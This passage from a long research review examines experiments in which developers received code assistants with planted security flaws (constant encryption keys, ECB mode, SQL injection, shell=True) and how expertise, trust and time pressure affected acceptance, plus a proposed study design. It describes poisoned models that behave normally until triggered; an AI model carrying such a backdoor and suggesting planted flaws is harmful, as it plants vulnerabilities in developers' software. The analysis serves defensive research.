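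Oh and colleagues name these three as the only developers in the group who produced secure code, and conclude that knowledge of vulnerabilities and caution about assistants lead to better code. This seems generous, since all ten people in the group ended up with a constant key, so none of the three submitted a secure encryption program. Also, only some of the three developers' departures from the suggestions were reactions to a flaw. G6 changed the encryption mode, and G7 repaired the query, partly repaired the shell command and tried to repair the key. In four cases out of 40, then, a developer's actions show that they had noticed something wrong with the code.

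Other developers may have noticed a flaw and kept it anyway, but the published results don't include how many said yes when asked about this in the exit interview. Four out of 40 is therefore the minimum number who noticed.

### Inconsistencies and limitations

The published results are inconsistent about which control developer avoided the SQL flaw. In the table of individual results it is N6, whose encryption program failed. In the description of how the control group worked it is N2, who reportedly made the query safe by accident while trying to remove errors. In the analysis by experience, the researchers write that N6 failed the database task too, but then list N6 and N3 among the people who prevented SQL injection. N3 is probably a misprint for C3, a completion developer who has a safe query in the table but is missing from that list.

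This uncertainty hardly affects the group's rate. If only N6's or only N2's query was safe, nine out of ten queries were vulnerable. If N6 failed and N2's query was safe, eight out of nine were vulnerable, or 89%. The uncertainty matters more when comparing kinds of developer, because one person can change the result for a small subgroup.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge limitations including tasks unrelated to the participants' jobs, a sample weighted toward C and C++ programmers, and recruitment from only three companies. They add that the security specialists differed in their knowledge and that some were unfamiliar with the misuse of encryption.

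The model is another limitation. CodeGen is much smaller than the models behind current assistants, and a better assistant could change the result in either direction. Developers who doubt a clumsy tool, as G10 did, might accept the same flaw from one that is usually right. But current assistants can also answer questions about their code, and a developer who asks about security might get a useful answer, unless the attacker has anticipated the question.

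### Assistants that nobody had poisoned

The study had no group with a clean assistant, so only other experiments can give a rough idea of how much an ordinary one would have changed the result.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared developers who used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The 159 participants, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, built part of a web application with user accounts. Two researchers checked each program for five kinds of vulnerability, including SQL injection and insecure password storage, and also ran two automated scanners. They found no significant difference in security between the three groups. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. The researchers also asked everyone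 to pay attention to security, which Oh and colleagues deliberately avoided doing.

Even in this study, it was hard to control which AI tools participants used. The researchers excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished for breaking the rules on AI tools, including seven in the group without AI who had used one.

Earlier experiments on AI assistants and code security had conflicting results, according to a literature review by Jost and colleagues. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with an assistant wrote security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. Perry and colleagues found that the assistant made code less secure. Asare and colleagues found that solutions to a harder problem were more secure with GitHub Copilot, but found no effect on an easier one. A more recent experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026),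 had 44 professional developers work both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on complex tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it.

Across these experiments, ordinary assistants have small or inconsistent effects on security. An excess of 56 or 69 points is much larger, so the planted flaws probably account for most of it. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. A clean copy of CodeGen might also have suggested ECB or a constant key some of the time, because both are common in the public code it was trained on.

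### Is there a replication?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an assistant from 2025 or 2026. The 2025 study by Naiakshina and colleagues also planted a flaw, but it used a single password task and compared ways of helping developers, so it addresses a different question.

The closest experiment is by Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*. Eight participants used ChatGPT through an account whose settings the researchers had altered, and 13 used it in a browser the researchers had altered. The model itself was unchanged. The sessions took place between November 2024 and May 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. The participants were mostly graduate students with some training in security. They were unpaid and had no time limit. In one task they wrote a program that saves website comments in a database and displays the latest five, and in the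 other they wrote a program that encrypts and decrypts text.

Seven of the eight people with the altered account submitted both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 with the altered browser. Together, that is 17 of 21 (81%, 95% confidence interval 58% to 95%). In the generation group of Oh and colleagues, eight of the ten developers accepted a planted flaw in both the encryption task and the database task. The two rates are very close, though some of that must be luck, given the small samples and the differences between the experiments. Still, participants with the larger, more capable assistant were no better at avoiding the planted flaws.

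Four people escaped, but none of the 21 appears to have avoided a flaw by recognising it. Ryu and colleagues attribute two of the escapes to shortcomings in their own set-up. A third participant typed the code out by hand, which bypassed the altered browser. The fourth noticed that the wrong code appeared when they pasted, but thought it was left over from the previous participant. One person noticed that the browser had marked the ChatGPT page as not secure, but submitted both flaws anyway.

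Before the main experiment with the altered browser, Ryu and colleagues tried an early version on 22 other people, whom they left out of the results. Seventeen of these submitted clean code, mostly because the tampering worked badly, but the researchers classed four participants as having resisted it. One of those four had recognised the SQL injection and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. The researchers then used what they had learned to improve the set-up. Excluding the pilot is defensible, because an attacker would also refine the attack, but the published rate describes people who faced it after the researchers had fixed the parts that gave it away.

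The experiment also had no control group, either without an assistant or with an untampered ChatGPT. Its result of 17 out of 21 can therefore be compared with the acceptance rates from the laboratory study, but not used to calculate excess vulnerability. How much the tampering added is especially unclear for the database task, where nine of ten professionals wrote the same kind of flaw without any help.

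## Whether expertise helps

The developers in the laboratory study were professionals, and most of those with the code generation tool still submitted every planted flaw. More expertise might have protected them. Glas and colleagues share the common view that seasoned developers have the knowledge and experience to spot insecure code, but they add that such developers can also trust an assistant too much. "Seasoned" can mean that a person has programmed for many years, works in security, or knows about the particular flaw on the screen, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A security specialist who analyses malware, for instance, may not know which encryption modes are safe.

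Knowing about the particular flaw is the best-supported defence, although the evidence is indirect and people often fail to use what they know. More years of programming seem to make a small difference at most, and working in security made no consistent difference.

### Years of programming

Oh and colleagues expected developers with at least four years of experience to write more secure code than those with less, but the less experienced group did slightly better on three of the four flaws. Several of their percentages don't match their counts. For example, they report four out of 13 as 69.23% instead of 30.8%, and seven out of 16 as 41.18%, which is the figure for seven out of 17. The table below shows the share of secure results, recalculated from the counts.

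| Secure result | Four years or more | Under four years |
|---|---|---|
| Random key | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Secure encryption mode | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Safe database query | 2 of 17 (12%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Safe shell command | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

The first two rows leave out N6, whose encryption program failed. In the last row, one of the two counts must be one too high, because the individual results include 14 vulnerable shell commands and the comparison by experience includes only 13. Correcting either count would leave the groups within about 13 percentage points of each other. None of the four differences is close to statistically significant.

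It is also unclear what the four-year cutoff measures. Oh and colleagues report that the 30 developers averaged ten years of programming experience, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If 13 of them had programmed for less than four years, the standard deviation would have to be larger than 5.2. The comparison may therefore use another count, such as years in a job. It also combines all three groups, so if a smaller share of the less experienced developers had the code generation tool, they would look more careful than they were.

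Oh and colleagues also tested whether years of experience correlated with the attack's success in each task, and found no significant correlation. With 30 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.2 less than one time in five.

Jost and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between general programming experience and security scores in their larger experiment with Gemini. The freelancers reported between one and 40 years of experience, with a median of five. Each program scored one point for each of the five vulnerabilities that the developer avoided. The researchers analysed the 138 programs that worked, using a regression that also accounted for the AI tool, any security experience, the workload participants reported, and their confidence in their own security skills.

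Developers with more years of programming scored higher, and the effect was statistically significant, but its size is less clear because Jost and colleagues report two figures. In their text, one standard deviation more experience (about five years) multiplies the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 1.43. In their results table, the factor is 1.23, which fits the simple correlation better. For a developer with the average score of about 2 out of 5, the smaller factor means that five more years of programming add roughly a quarter of a point.

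Experienced developers wrote slightly safer programs when the researchers had told everyone to pay attention to security, but this doesn't show that they were better at noticing bad suggestions. Nobody had planted a flaw in Gemini's answers. The regression also didn't test whether experience mattered more with Gemini than without it, so the experienced developers may simply have written better code themselves. Eleven participants who used Gemini said they relied on their own knowledge or experience to check its output, but the researchers had only the finished programs and survey answers, so they couldn't observe the checking.

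Experiments on developers without AI have also had mixed results on years of experience. According to the literature review by Jost and colleagues, Acar and colleagues found that more years of experience went with better security among 307 GitHub users. Naiakshina and colleagues found that years of Java experience had no significant effect among students who built a registration feature, though students probably differ too little in experience to test for an effect well.

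In an experiment with 30 reviewers hired to look for vulnerabilities in the code of a web content management system, neither experience nor education correlated with how well they did, although their results varied widely. The system had seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and no reviewer found all of them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the experiment.

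Unlike someone using a poisoned assistant, these reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws, which made their task much easier in that respect. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to call something a problem. The sample was no larger than the laboratory study's, so this experiment could also have missed a weak effect of experience.

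Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them do a security-related coding task with Gemini CLI, a version of Google's assistant that runs in a text terminal. They grouped the engineers by whether they had started their careers before AI assistants were widely available, adopted them mid-career, or used them throughout their careers. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how secure their work was. With about five people per group, only a very strong pattern would have been visible, but like the other results, this one showed no sign of a large benefit from a long career.

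### A job in security

Each group in the laboratory study included four security specialists, who worked mainly in cybersecurity. Oh and colleagues classed the other 18 participants as non-security developers, but most of them built tools for analysing compiled programs, which the researchers describe as indirectly relevant to security. These developers may therefore have known more about security than the average programmer, which would make any difference between them and the specialists harder to detect.

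The table below tallies the individual results by developer type. Each person with a working program contributes four outcomes, one for each planted flaw.

| Outcome | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted planted flaw, generation tool | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Accepted planted flaw, completion tool | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Vulnerable result, generation tool | 12 of 16 (75%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
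| Vulnerable result, completion tool | 13 of 16 (81%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Vulnerable result, no tool | 9 of 16 (56%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

Specialists accepted fewer planted flaws than other developers when using the generation tool, but more than three times as large a share when using the completion tool. Across both tools, specialists accepted 20 of 32 (63%) and the others 26 of 48 (54%). Oh and colleagues left the control group out of this comparison. Specialists did worse in that group too, so their poor results with the completion tool may have had little to do with the suggestions.

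Neither difference is strong evidence about whether expertise helps. A permutation test on the number of flaws each person accepted gives a p-value of about 0.40 for the generation tool and 0.03 for the completion tool. The completion-tool result, where specialists did worse, depends heavily on individuals. If C8, the specialist who accepted ECB and a constant key while trying to fix errors, had accepted only one of them, the p-value would have been 0.06. The 0.03 result is also one of several comparisons, and the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck grows with the number of comparisons.

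The result for the generation group is just as sensitive to individual participants. G10, who rejected the tool's code because he doubted that it worked, accounts for three of the five planted flaws that specialists avoided. Without him, specialists accepted ten of 12 flaws (83%), close to the 92% for the others. G7 avoided the other two flaws by rewriting or filtering the database query and the shell command.

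Four specialists per group are too few to show whether expertise helps. Suppose all six non-specialists in a group accept a flaw. Fisher's exact test would then find a significant difference only if at least three of the four specialists rejected it. Even if working in security halved a person's chance of accepting the flaw, from certain to 50%, the difference would be significant in only about three experiments out of ten.

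Job title alone explains little of the results for individual flaws. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a random encryption key, whereas two of the 12 other developers did. All six non-specialists with the completion tool chose a secure encryption mode, but three of the four specialists accepted ECB. Copying from web pages doesn't obviously account for this, because five of the six non-specialists and three of the four specialists pasted or typed out code they had found online. In the exit interviews, Oh and colleagues found that the non-specialists who wrote secure code didn't know much about secure coding. They had mostly followed examples on the web and checked only that the program worked.

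Jost and colleagues did not find that a background in security helped either. The 82 developers with some security experience averaged 1.95 points out of 5, and the 56 without any averaged 2.20. The difference was not significant at either published p-value (0.058 in the text, 0.151 in the table). Participants who used no AI scored almost the same with security experience (1.81) as without it (1.80). Most of the gap came from the group with the paid version of Gemini, where the 19 people without security experience averaged 2.68 and the 31 with it averaged 2.00.

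Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident and paid less attention. They can't test this directly with their data, but participants' confidence in their own security skills, measured separately, had no significant relationship with the score. A simpler explanation is that "security experience" was a very broad category, which included anyone who had taken a course, developed a security feature or worked on security in their spare time. Only ten of the original 159 participants had worked at a security company. The result therefore mostly applies to people with a little security training and is weak evidence about full-time specialists.

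Other evidence is mixed. Jost and colleagues report that in Perry and colleagues' experiment, which used an unpoisoned assistant, participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the AI's code. But in Ryu and colleagues' experiment, most participants had some security training, and most submitted code with both planted flaws.

### Knowledge of the particular flaw

A specialist may know a lot about one kind of flaw and almost nothing about another. The survey that Oh and colleagues ran before the laboratory study supports this. Of its 238 respondents, 98 found the key management flaw and 44 found the AES encryption flaw, including 20 who found both. The other 116, nearly half, found neither.

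The answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Among the 98 people who found the key management flaw, 20% also found the encryption flaw, compared with 17% of the 140 who missed the first flaw. If most correct answers had come from a general skill at spotting vulnerabilities, people who got one right should have done much better on the other. Both snippets were about cryptography, so one might have expected some overlap. However, two questions make a very short test, and lucky guesses would weaken any link between the answers.

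Respondents' self-reported security background did little to predict whether they would find the flaws. Of the 238 respondents, 194 said they had some experience in computer security, and 163 had taken a university course in it. Of the 116 people who found neither flaw, at least 72 had security experience, since only 44 respondents had none. Oh and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.18 between self-reported background and quiz score. This statistic measures how closely two rankings agree, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 meaning perfect agreement. With 238 people, the correlation was statistically significant but weak. The quiz had only three possible scores, so a longer one that distinguished people more finely might have shown a stronger relationship.

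G7, the specialist who tried to write secure code for every task, fits this pattern: G7 repaired the database query but left ECB mode in place. G7 had only one year of experience and seems to have known about some of the four flaws but not others, whereas someone with a general talent for security might have caught or at least questioned them all. Oh and colleagues report that most of the security specialists were unfamiliar with secure practices in cryptography, which would explain why so many accepted the constant key.

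The study by Jost and colleagues also suggests that people defend against the flaws they have in mind. Nineteen participants said they had taken steps to prevent SQL injection, and 7% to 21% of the programs were vulnerable to it, depending on the group. Only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, and 93% to 96% of the programs were vulnerable to that. Everyone had been told to pay attention to security, so the difference probably reflects which flaws developers knew about. Ease also matters, because making a database query safe takes only a small change to one line, whereas preventing request forgery usually means adding a protection to every form.

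One participant with the paid version of Gemini described how security knowledge can stop a bad suggestion. Gemini's first suggestions for registration and login stored passwords in plain text, but the participant already knew how programs should store passwords and tested each piece of generated code for security as well as function. Another participant, who had the free version, trusted the generated code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Both accounts are self-reports.

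When Oh and colleagues asked the security specialists about the possible security problems in the tasks, including SQL injection, most already knew about them. Yet 10 of the 12 specialists (83%) had just submitted a database query that was open to SQL injection, compared with 16 of the 18 other developers (89%). The specialists generally said they had concentrated on making the program work. Participant C8 said he was rushing to finish and had no time to think about secure coding.

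Bappy and colleagues saw the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in 15 engineers who had just discussed security in an interview. None included a security requirement in their first request to the assistant, not even those who had described the relevant vulnerabilities. The researchers conclude that developers now tend to think about security when they review code, not when they ask for it. A developer who works this way would check for a planted flaw only during review, and would have to remember what to look for in code that already seems to work.

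The laboratory study could have tested the role of specific knowledge more directly. Oh and colleagues gave all 30 developers a security quiz in the exit interview, but their published comparison groups people by job and years of experience. Comparing each developer's answer about a flaw with how they had handled the same flaw an hour earlier would show how many accepted code they could have recognised as insecure. However, a quiz after the tasks may partly measure what participants have just worked out from the questions, and giving it before the tasks would prime them.

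## Trust in the tool and time pressure

Some developers in the laboratory study knew about the kinds of flaws they accepted but never looked for them. How closely programmers check a suggestion may depend on how much they trust the tool and how much time they have. Researchers have surveyed many programmers about trust, but the answers were a poor guide to behaviour. Almost no one has tested the effect of time pressure.

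### What programmers said about trust

Before their laboratory study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, of whom 24 were full-time developers and 83% had some experience of paid programming. Respondents also rated how often they trusted the code from each kind of AI coding tool, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

| Answer | Code completion tools | Code generation tools |
|---|---|---|
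| Always or often | 50.8% | 12.2% |
| Middle answer | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Rarely or never | 8.4% | 36.6% |

Nobody chose "always" for generation tools. In the laboratory, developers accepted far more planted flaws from the generation tool than from the completion tool, although people with these views might be expected to take more care with a generation tool.

Respondents' reasons for trusting or distrusting the tools were mostly about whether the code worked. Of the 151 people who explained why they trusted completion tools, 59 (39%, though the paper's figure is 30.1%) said the suggestions were accurate. Of the 44 who explained why they trusted generation tools, 28 said the code was correct. Of the 140 who explained why they distrusted generation tools, 83 complained of bugs or errors and 51 said the code didn't meet their expectations. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for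 trust or distrust.

Twenty respondents trusted completion tools because they believed that the code came from official documentation. This is partly true of older tools such as IntelliSense, the suggestion list built into Visual Studio Code, which 166 of the 205 respondents who used completion tools named. IntelliSense traditionally looks up names and parameters in the program and its libraries. There is no such assurance for code from a language model trained on public code. Three respondents worried about the sources behind generation tools, and one of them pointed out that the models learn from answers nobody has reviewed.

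The low rating for generation tools may partly reflect unfamiliarity. The published percentages appear to include all 238 respondents, 106 of whom had never used a generation tool. Oh and colleagues don't report users' and non-users' ratings separately.

Respondents who reported security experience trusted AI-generated code more than those who reported none (p < 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). Oh and colleagues suggest that the experienced respondents felt able to find and fix any problems. If so, many of them were probably overconfident, because security experience only weakly predicted scores on the survey's security quiz. Trust did not differ significantly by quiz score (p = 0.07).

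Oh and colleagues later emailed respondents to ask whether they knew about poisoning attacks, and 91.9% of those who replied did not. The paper doesn't report how many replied. A separate follow-up question about how often people used the tools drew 59 replies, but this one must have drawn a different number, because no whole number of people out of 59 gives 91.9%. People who had heard of poisoning may also have been more or less inclined to reply. Still, most programmers in 2023 probably didn't know about an attack that few people outside security research discussed.

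### Why trust and behaviour came apart

Professional status doesn't seem to account for the reversal between the survey and the laboratory study. Most survey respondents were students and everyone in the laboratory was a professional, but the 24 full-time developers in the survey preferred completion tools even more strongly than the students did. Eighteen of them usually trusted completion tools, and three usually trusted generation tools. Oh and colleagues do not report how far the 30 laboratory developers trusted the tools they used, so nobody can compare each person's trust with what they accepted.

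The recordings support another explanation, that developers with the completion tool had fewer chances to accept a planted flaw because they took so much of their code from the web. They could have done this even if they trusted the tool. This probably explains much of the gap between the two groups, but the published results don't show how readily developers accepted a planted flaw once they had seen it.

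Programmers' distrust of generation tools may not always protect them. Someone who expects bugs will run the code, but in the laboratory study all the code with planted flaws ran successfully. The successful run may then remove the doubt that made the programmer careful. This explanation fits the survey answers and the behaviour of most of the generation group. G10 is an exception, because his doubts about the tool protected him from some planted flaws.

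Convenience may matter more than trust. In the survey, 132 respondents had used a generation tool, but only about 29 said they usually trusted such tools, so at least 103 had used one without usually trusting them. The correlation between trust and use was statistically significant but fairly weak, at 0.30 for completion tools and 0.26 for generation tools. Programmers may regard a generated snippet as a draft to be checked and then check it less thoroughly than they intended.

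The existing data can't separate the last two explanations, because both predict that people will accept working code from a tool they claim to distrust. An experiment could do so by varying the tool's reliability. Half the participants would first use an assistant that made obvious mistakes in harmless tasks, and the other half would use one that made none. Both groups would then receive the same planted flaw. If distrust only makes people test whether code works, the two groups should accept the flaw about equally often.

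### Ordinary assistants and misplaced confidence

Three earlier experiments show how programmers treated assistants that nobody had tampered with. The experiments used early tools, two of them versions of Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current products. The ways participants relied on the tools have probably changed less.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 participants access to Codex in a separate window, while 14 others worked without it. Most participants were students at two American universities. They had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague. The instructions called the tasks "security-related", so these participants knew more about the study's purpose than those in the poisoning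 experiment did. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers rated fully secure.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Keep file access inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

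Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The results for the first four tasks all point that way, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In a regression that pooled the tasks and controlled for programming experience, security courses and student status, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056). In separate regressions for each task, none of the assistant's effects remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

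The database result is also reported inconsistently. In the paper's text, 7% of the control group (one person out of 14) wrote a query open to SQL injection, compared with 36% of the assisted group. In the results table, the control figure is 21% (three people), and only this figure makes the group's results add up to 100%. The published p-value of 0.041 matches a count of one person, but a count of three would give about 0.32.

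In every task, participants with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Those who submitted insecure answers also reported more trust in the assistant than those who submitted secure ones. For message signing, the average trust rating was 3.53 out of 5 among people with insecure answers, compared with 1.0 from the only one of the 33 who gave a secure answer. The pattern appeared in all five tasks, so it is more believable than any one comparison. It doesn't show that trust caused the insecure code, since people who know the subject well are likely both to write safer code and to see more faults in the assistant's suggestions.

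Participant 1008's session shows how passing tests can give a programmer confidence in insecure code. The participant asked for code to sign a message and received an answer with a security weakness and a missing import line. They used the error messages to work out which library to import, wrote tests to check that the signature was correct, and submitted the code when it passed. They did more testing than many programmers would, but none of their tests could reveal the weakness.

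Security experience had a different effect here than in the survey by Oh and colleagues. Participants without it copied 25% of the assistant's answers in the database task and 22% in the encryption task, compared with 7% and 9% for those who had it. In the message signing task, participants with security experience copied slightly more (17% against 15%). The survey and the experiment could both be right. Programmers with a security background may say they trust these tools because they expect to check the output, and then copy less of it because they do check. The results may also differ because the survey measured a general attitude and the experiment measured copying in particular tasks.

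Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write functions for a shopping list in C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves and can easily make dangerous mistakes. Half the students had suggestions from Codex in their editor, and everyone had two weeks. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security bugs.

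The study tested whether the assisted group did more than 10% worse, not whether it did worse at all. The 10% margin comes from medical trials, where researchers use it to decide whether a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The test ruled out a difference that large in severe bugs per line of code among functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed doing so among functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers the number of bugs per line, but they had slightly more severe bugs per function (2.21 against 2.09 among functions that compiled).

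Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted students' bugs came from. The students typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions, with or without later changes. Since the students also wrote about 60% of the code, the model's lines were about as buggy as their own. For one kind of bug, in which a program may use memory after releasing it, the researchers checked where the mistake first appeared in the work of 24 students, and in 17 cases it was in a suggestion. One student was offered it in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them and had four copies in the finished program. Nobody had planted this bug, but students accepted it much as developers accepted planted flaws.

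Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tried to settle the disagreement. Their 25 participants, again mostly students, each solved two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The researchers told them to write secure code, and scored each solution from 0 to 100 by how many of a fixed list of vulnerabilities it avoided. The average score on the easier problem was 77 with Copilot and 81 without. On the harder one it was 57 with Copilot and 50 without. Neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36), so the apparent benefit on the harder problem may well be chance.

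### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to one cause. Asare and colleagues think the most important difference is the tool, since each study used a different one. Perry and colleagues used a more capable version of Codex than Sandoval and colleagues did, so it is less obvious why their participants did worse. But they put it in a separate window, where people asked for complete answers and copied them over, while the students in *Lost at C* received short suggestions as they typed. The poisoning experiment found a similar contrast between generation and completion, though its developers were also getting code from the web.

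The type of task probably matters a lot. In C, both groups of students made about two severe mistakes per function, so an assistant could hardly make their code worse. The same was true of the database task in the laboratory study. Encryption and message signing are different because a programmer who reads a good library's documentation may get a secure answer without knowing why it is secure. With an assistant that answers immediately, the programmer has no reason to read the documentation. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task, which supports this explanation.

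The findings of Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues may disagree less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues looked for a difference and found one of uncertain size, while Sandoval and colleagues looked for evidence that any difference was small. With groups of 14 to 33 people, the two studies could have reached these conclusions even if their assistants had the same modest effect on security.

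These experiments also show why an attacker can rely on trust that programmers have developed because the tool is useful. In the Copilot study, participants accepted 84% of the suggestions and edited about a fifth of those they accepted. Sixteen of the 25 gave the tool the highest rating for helpfulness. Most of the code they accepted did what they wanted, so accepting the next suggestion was reasonable. A poisoned model that behaves normally except when it meets its trigger would build the same record of useful suggestions before it suggested a planted flaw.

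### What is known about time pressure

Programmers often say they would check code more carefully if they had more time. The direct evidence from poisoned suggestions is limited to what a few people said and did in the laboratory study, mainly that C8 said he was too rushed to think about secure coding and G7 went back to the tool's constant key when time ran short. Most of the security specialists also said they focused on functionality because time was limited.

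G7's case is more informative because the developer had noticed the problem and begun to fix it, and might have finished with another half hour. C8's explanation is harder to assess because he gave it after the researchers had asked about security, and it is more comfortable to blame a lack of time than to admit to not paying attention.

Everyone in the study worked under the same conditions, and Oh and colleagues do not report how long the sessions lasted, so the results can't show how much the time limit mattered. Users of the generation tool should have had the most time left for checking, since it wrote most of their code and they found the tasks easier than the other groups did. They still accepted the most planted flaws, which is some evidence against time pressure as the main cause.

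Other experiments suggest that generous time limits are not enough to make people check for security. Ryu and colleagues set no time limit, yet most of their participants submitted both planted flaws. The students in *Lost at C* had two weeks, and the researchers concluded that those with an assistant did not use the time it saved to fix bugs. In the study by Perry and colleagues, the average times per task add up to less than the two hours allowed, which means many participants could have kept checking. But people without a deadline can still be in a hurry, especially if they are unpaid or have other work to do.

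Asare and colleagues describe one way pressure might increase reliance on an assistant. Their harder problem took participants 43 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the easier one, and five of the 25 used the whole hour. They suggest that people who are struggling stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the quality of Copilot's code stays the same. This could explain why Copilot seemed to help on the harder problem, if it helped at all. With a poisoned assistant, the same behaviour would be harmful, because people would be relying on the tool just when it offered the planted flaw. However, participants accepted almost the same share of suggestions on both problems (84% and 85%), and the share they edited fell only from 22% to 17%.

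### Experiments with deadlines

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned programmers shorter or longer deadlines for finding vulnerabilities or reviewing code, with or without AI, and none that did so with poisoned suggestions. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of software work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes a manual testing experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people under time pressure found fewer defects overall but more per hour (p < 0.001 for both). In a related experiment on reviewing software requirements, people under time pressure again worked more efficiently (p = 0.002). They also found fewer defects, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.342).

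These results suggest that people who are short of time skip the slower parts of checking. The review also describes Fehrenbacher and Smith's experiment on buying software, in which participants under time pressure concentrated on broader topics, while those with more time looked more closely at details (p = 0.013). A planted flaw can be a single argument in a function call, so it may be the kind of detail that people skip first. But testers and requirements reviewers know that their job is to find faults, whereas a programmer using an assistant usually has another goal and might spend any extra time on features.

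*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists findings from different professions that time pressure adds more errors to complex tasks than to simple ones, and that experienced workers suffer less from it. If this applied to poisoned suggestions, deadlines would do the most harm to inexperienced programmers working with unfamiliar libraries. The review presents these findings as ideas to test in software development, so they can suggest hypotheses but can't be used to estimate the effect.

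Two code-review experiments offer practical models for testing the effect of time pressure, though neither varied the time allowed. *Less is More* (2022) randomly assigned developers to different security instructions and checklists in an online tool that resembled Gerrit, a popular code-review system. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) varied how visible an attack was in the code and asked participants how long any interruptions had lasted. Interruptions would matter even more in an experiment on deadlines, because a ten-minute phone call effectively shortens the participant's time limit.

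### A design that would test it

To find out whether time pressure makes people accept planted flaws, researchers would have to assign time limits at random and keep everything else the same. They could run a pilot to measure how long programmers take to produce working code. The strict limit might be the time in which about three-quarters of the pilot group finished, and the generous limit twice that. Participants would need to know their limit from the start, since pressure affects how people plan their work as well as what they do in the final minutes.

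Each participant would complete several tasks, some with a poisoned suggestion and others with a clean one, in random order. The researchers would prepare the assistant's first answer in advance. After that, participants could ask the assistant questions, search the web or write their own version, so that they could make use of any extra time. At each time limit, a control group would work without an assistant, because a deadline may also make people's own code worse.

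Screen recordings would show how much time each participant had left when they accepted or rejected the suggestion. Participants could also rate their trust in the assistant after a few harmless practice tasks, before they see a planted flaw. The researchers could then check whether people with the same level of trust behave differently under the two time limits.

More people will fail to finish under the strict time limit, and they may be the careful ones who spent their time repairing the flaw. Excluding them would make the deadline appear more harmful than it was, while counting every unfinished program as safe would make it appear less harmful. The researchers could report the share of all participants who submitted the planted flaw, list unfinished work separately, and check the recordings to see whether those who didn't finish had noticed anything.

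The experiment would also have to be much larger than the laboratory study. If each programmer saw one planted flaw, and acceptance rates were 80% under the strict limit and 60% under the generous one, researchers would need about 82 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the rates were 90% and 80%, they would need about 199 per group. Using several flaws per person would reduce these numbers somewhat.

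The choice of flaw matters for the same reason. If nearly everyone accepts a flaw when they have plenty of time, as the generation group did with the constant key, a deadline can hardly raise the acceptance rate. With a flaw that about half of a pilot group accepted, researchers could see whether extra time helps people reject it and whether a deadline leads more people to accept it.

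## How the visibility of the flaw changes detection

Extra time for checking helps little if a programmer looks at a flaw and sees nothing wrong. Some flaws are a single argument that looks out of place, like `shell=True` in a call that otherwise contains only a command. Others look like the code around them, such as a database query that joins strings together. It resembles the harmless string handling in most programs, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection will see a problem. If the flaw is a missing check, there is no faulty line to see, and the reader has to think of the line that should be there.

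How well known a flaw is can matter as much as how it looks. Anyone who has learned that ECB is unsafe will recognise the name `MODE_ECB`, but to other readers it is just another abbreviation. Position may also matter, because people who read a lot of code may pay less attention to the later parts. To measure the effect of one of these properties, researchers have to vary it and keep the others the same, which is difficult because a flaw that looks odd is often well known too.

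### Two flaws in one snippet

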